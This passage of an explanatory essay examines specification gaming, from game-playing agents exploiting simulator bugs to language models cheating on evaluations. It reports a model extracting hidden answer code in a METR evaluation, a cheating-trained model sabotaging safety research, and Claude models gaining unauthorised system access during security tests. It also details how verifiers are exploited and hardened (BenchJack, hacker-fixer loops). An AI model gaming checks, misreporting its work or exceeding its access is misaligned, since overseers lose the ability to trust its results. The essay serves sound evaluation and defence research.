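| Hide-and-seek: ramps through walls | Staying out of sight | Malfunction | Yes | None | Yes |
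| Aircraft brake | Stopping with little strain | Malfunction | No | None | Yes, in the simulator |
| *NERO*: walking up walls | Getting past obstacles | Malfunction | Yes | Loophole closed | Yes |
| Vibrating soft robots | Travelling across the ground | Badly designed rule that made collisions fail | Only in the simulator | Damping, minimum size and time step | Yes, in the simulator |
| *Q\*bert*: luring enemies | Game score | Accounts disagree | High score, but no progress | None | After checking the lives |
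| *Q\*bert*: blinking platforms | Game score | Malfunction, cause unknown | High score, but the game stops advancing | None | Yes |
| Learned *Doom* | Survival | Learned model misrepresented the game | Only in the copy | More randomness | No |

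## Does calling an exploit a bug change what it teaches?

Foerster, who worked on the *StarCraft II* benchmark in which agents farmed Protoss shields, told Dharna and colleagues about a second surprise, from experiments without shaping rewards. As the reward went up, the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training software controlled the soldiers. Outside that area, the game's built-in computer player took over, and it was good enough to win.

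The wins were real, so neither the reward nor the win rate revealed the exploit. But *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* describes the benchmark as focused on micromanagement, the fine control of individual units, and the agents had handed that job to another program. A playtester would call this a harness artifact. The software that connected the agents to the game made the exploit possible, so an ordinary player couldn't use it and the game's makers had nothing to fix.

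### Sorting cases by their repair

The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues therefore list the case under environmental weaknesses, but say they would have listed it under flawed rewards if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for handing over control.

Sorting exploits by repair helps benchmark maintainers see what was changed and where to look if the behaviour returns. It is a poor guide to the cause, since one behaviour can have two adequate repairs. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the built-in player wins 80% of battles, and the agents win 50% when they fight for themselves. Leaving the area then earns 0.6 on average and staying earns 0, so any penalty above 0.6 for leaving would keep the agents inside. Changing the boundary would also keep them inside, so the category depends on which repair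 the researchers chose after the behaviour had appeared.

The boundary repair is more robust than the penalty, though, because it doesn't depend on the agents' skill. Early in training, the agents might win only 10% of their own battles, for a return of −0.8, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.4. If they lost every battle, for a return of −1, it would have to exceed 1.6. The boundary repair also protects other teams who use the benchmark with their own rewards.

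Some cases don't fit either category well. When hiders ran away, the hide-and-seek researchers responded by changing both the environment and the reward. Dharna and colleagues give this as their reason for listing the case under the environment, but it is an equally good reason to list it under the reward.

Their collection also describes an OpenAI agent that learned *Minecraft* by imitating videos of human players and then trained on a reward for obtaining items. A glitch in the crafting menu could make an item the agent hadn't crafted appear in its inventory. The item was useless and the game recorded no crafting, but the reward counted it. The agent learned to collect these phantom items, which kept it from making the tools it needed next. A programmer could repair the menu, or the researchers could reward only crafting that the game records. Dharna and colleagues list this case with their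 examples of large pretrained models rather than under either heading.

### Is the environment part of the specification?

The best argument for treating the reward and the environment as one specification, as Krakovna and colleagues do, is that neither determines the agent's behaviour alone. Dharna and colleagues say the boat in *CoastRunners* probably wouldn't have circled forever if the course had had no lagoon or the targets had been in slightly different places, even though the scoring would have been the same. A designer who checks only the reward can therefore miss problems that depend on the course.

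The argument for separating game bugs from reward faults is that they need different remedies, often from different people. Dharna and colleagues organise their collection this way, although they agree that reward and environment jointly specify the task. Krakovna is an author of both papers, so the two views can't be strictly opposed. Treating reward and environment as a joint specification describes what the designer has to get right, while separating them helps identify what to change when something has gone wrong.

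A third view is that the rules as programmed are the game, so an agent that uses them is playing legitimately. Krakovna and colleagues adopt this view only for testing learning algorithms, where they call specification gaming "a good sign". They consider such gaming a problem in an agent that somebody wants to use.

The examples given by Krakovna and colleagues are a good argument for the third view. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. In an experiment, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the undesirable, while someone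 who accepts only the programmed rules at least has a standard that anyone can check.

But that standard may have little to do with why researchers ran the experiment. The *StarCraft II* agents were winning by the programmed rules, but the researchers still learned almost nothing about whether the agents could control soldiers. Game studios have the same difficulty with strafe jumping and the hockey goalie, where designers decide whether they want players to do what the code allows.

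### What a bug leaves unexplained

Playtesters have a more useful way to interpret these cases, because they already have to consider what the agent had a reason to do and what the game allowed. An exploit is evidence about the agent, the reward and the environment together, so finding a bug in the environment changes how much we can learn about the reward from the exploit.

The robot arm is strong evidence of a badly written reward, because the blocks behaved as real blocks would and the reward still favoured the wrong result. The *StarCraft II* hand-over is much weaker evidence. Winning was a sensible thing to reward, and an agent would have had the same reason to leave the area whether its reward was written carefully or carelessly. Seeing it leave therefore doesn't help to tell which kind of reward the researchers had written.

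Repairing the boundary removed one exploit but didn't change the training process, which would reinforce the next one just as readily. Whether the agent finds another exploit also depends on the agent, as the *Minecraft* experiment shows. The OpenAI researchers repeated the training with a version of the model that had also studied the first few minutes of human games, in which players nearly always craft basic tools. This version did not learn to collect the phantom items, even though they were still available. The researchers suspect that it had a stronger habit of crafting properly.

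Language models show a similar difference. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares related models and finds substantially more reward hacking in those given reinforcement learning after their initial training. This is an association, and the models may differ in other ways, but the tasks and environments can't explain the gap because they were the same for every model.

Most game-playing agents receive only observations and numbers, so nobody can tell them that an exploit is a bug. A language model can read instructions, so the label given to an exploit may affect what training teaches. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses prompts that describe the same exploits in very different ways. One tells the model that finding exploits is helpful because the training run is meant to test the environments, which is close to what a playtester is asked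 to do. Another says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use the exploits.

According to Particle News, a study by the AI company Anthropic found that a model trained to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other settings, for instance by sabotaging safety research. When the instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, this wider misbehaviour fell by roughly 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. This is a news summary of one company's results. If they hold up, calling an exploit acceptable can change what a model learns from it, but doesn't fix the exploit or stop the model from using it.

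### Do simulator bugs matter outside the simulator?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a bug is only one instance of a wrong assumption by the designer, and that real tasks contain wrong assumptions too. They are answering an objection they raise themselves, that bugs make these cases irrelevant to agents in the real world because ramps can't slide through real walls. Their example is a program that directs traffic. Its designers might assume that the road network's software has no security holes, or never think about the question, and a capable enough agent could find one.

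A 2002 experiment supports the reply because it used no simulator. Bird and Layzell, whose work Dharna and colleagues describe, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real electronic circuit. They wanted it to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second, and had removed the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. The best circuit earned a nearly perfect score by working as a radio, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory. The score measured stability over only 2 milliseconds, so a signal from outside the circuit could pass for a steady one. The researchers had wrongly assumed that any signal must come from the circuit.

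Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three more recent incidents with higher stakes, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking security tests with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and a configuration mistake in another company's test environment gave them internet access.

The objection is still right about individual exploits. The soft robots that vibrated across a simulated floor would not move on a real one, and an agent that can push ramps through one badly simulated corner has learned nothing it can use on a real building. But the method of trying many things and keeping whatever is rewarded may carry over. For an agent trained from scratch on one game, that method belongs mainly to the training process, and it matters when somebody trains the next agent. But a language model applies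 what it learned in training to its users' tasks. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that give models an incentive to misbehave.

### Three answers from one evaluation

How researchers classify exploits can also change a measurement by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026, METR reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

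METR's result depended on what it did with the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on four, solves three of the others and fails the remaining three. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes, and 50% if the evaluator drops them.

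Counting cheating as success follows the view that the programmed rules are the game, and here it would credit the model with work it hadn't done. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, which might have managed without the shortcut. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

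METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies the task forbids. METR has to decide how to count a run in either case, so calling an exploit a bug wouldn't settle that question. METR also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating depends on more than the model.

### Playtesting the tests

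AI developers now have a use for agents that cheat on purpose. They train and evaluate language models on large collections of tasks, such as repairing a program. Software called a verifier checks each result and sets the reward. A weak verifier can be exploited, like a badly built game level, so several teams have sent agents to look for exploits before anybody relies on the results.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, which audits a whole benchmark. It first finds where the verifier handles data that the tested agent controls, then looks for eight known kinds of flaw, and finally builds a working exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal evaluation, much as the hockey agents had to play with an ordinary controller. BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks and got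 nearly perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

The researchers then had a coding agent repair each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, only four benchmarks had become much harder to exploit. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero on two of them. The other benchmarks had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the verifier in the same process. Wang and colleagues say these are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". The distinction matters to maintainers here because if the design is at fault, another patch probably won't help.

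*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer repairs the verifier, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. In one set of tests, the researchers saved time by checking repairs only against a reference solution. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of compiling code along with the exploits, and the check missed this because the reference solution didn't compile code that way.

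*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that begins by moving the verifier to a separate workspace and copying over only the files it needs to check. The hacker is a relatively weak model, so it is allowed to read the verifier's code. Each repair then has to pass a review, accept a stored set of honest solutions, and let a new solver complete the task without hints. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but left out a file that a new honest solution needed, and only the new solver's attempt revealed the problem.

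The researchers tested the repaired verifiers with stronger models. These are the results per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work:

| Version | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed if the attacker can read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
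| Full method | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Without the checks on repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| Without changes to the list of copied files | 93.8% | 24.2% | 86.6% |

Without the checks, the verifier resisted attacks slightly better but rejected far more honest work. Leaving just one part of a task out of the repairs made attacks more successful (last row), which supports the view that a task's parts form one specification. Even with the full method, an attacker who could read the verifier succeeded in nearly two thirds of its attempts.

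### How often these checks are wrong

Zeng and colleagues also report an audit of 1,860 tasks in which three models tried to cheat without seeing the verifier. The models succeeded on 409, or 22%. Zhong and colleagues had earlier reported 323 out of 1,968, or 16%. Both groups count the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference seems to come from how they counted overlapping tasks.

A language model judged whether each passing run had cheated. About a quarter hadn't, even though the prompt told the agents to look for shortcuts. The researchers checked the first 49 environments flagged as exploitable by hand and found no false alarms. If those 49 were a random sample, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. The audit doesn't measure how many exploitable tasks the attackers missed, so the 22% is better read as a minimum.

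*Veritas* (2026) describes a way to reduce false alarms. One agent reads a verifier's code and reports suspected defects, and a second tries to refute each report. The researchers confirm a defect only after running a counterexample against the real verifier. They also tested the first agent on a verifier written to be correct and on one with a planted defect, much like the paired quests in BugGym. This test can expose an auditor that reports defects even in correct code, though two verifiers are too few to estimate an error rate.

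Developers have begun to use such checks before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an agent that looks for exploits in the training environments. The agent found many that the developers hadn't seen during training, and the developers kept making repairs until it could find no more. Such a search may still miss exploits, as may a second run of the hockey agents.

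Exploit hunters also have little reason to notice when a verifier rejects correct work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 verifier defects, of which 24 rejected good solutions and only 2 accepted bad ones. The false rejections are like places on a map where a character gets stuck, which a trained agent learns to avoid. Finding both kinds of defect requires testing the verifier with honest solutions as well as dishonest ones.

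The two kinds of error can also affect training differently. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a theoretical result that an unreliable verifier still teaches the right behaviour as long as it accepts correct work more often than incorrect work. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and a random 30% of wrong ones, correct answers still earn more reward on average. But if one wrong answer always passes, it earns more reward than a correct answer, which passes only 90% of the time, so training will favour the wrong one. The same paper cites research in which such systematic mistakes caused training to stall or collapse.

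### Separating the attempt from the result

An agent can also attempt an exploit that doesn't work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, records these failed attempts separately from successful ones. A judge gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on what the agent's commands and code did. A run that scores below 0.3 counts as honest. A score from 0.3 up to 0.85 means the agent probed for an exploit but didn't submit one. A score of 0.85 or higher means it submitted a deliberate bypass, which the benchmark labels "successful" if the verifier rewarded it and "detected" if it didn't.

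These labels avoid the trouble with sorting by repair, because they describe what the agent did and how the verifier responded. A bypass that earns no reward is evidence about the agent and counts in the verifier's favour. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs, but ordinary records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the reward. *BenchShield* could identify the conditions that made an exploit possible before any agent ran, but needed detailed records from the run to tell whether the exploit had worked.

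Researchers can also plant a fault to see how an agent responds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) presents a way to extend existing environments so that a program can reliably detect when an agent cheats. Anthropic has added a deliberately misconfigured security exercise to its pre-release tests. The exercise has no solution within the permitted area, so a model can either give up or leave that area.
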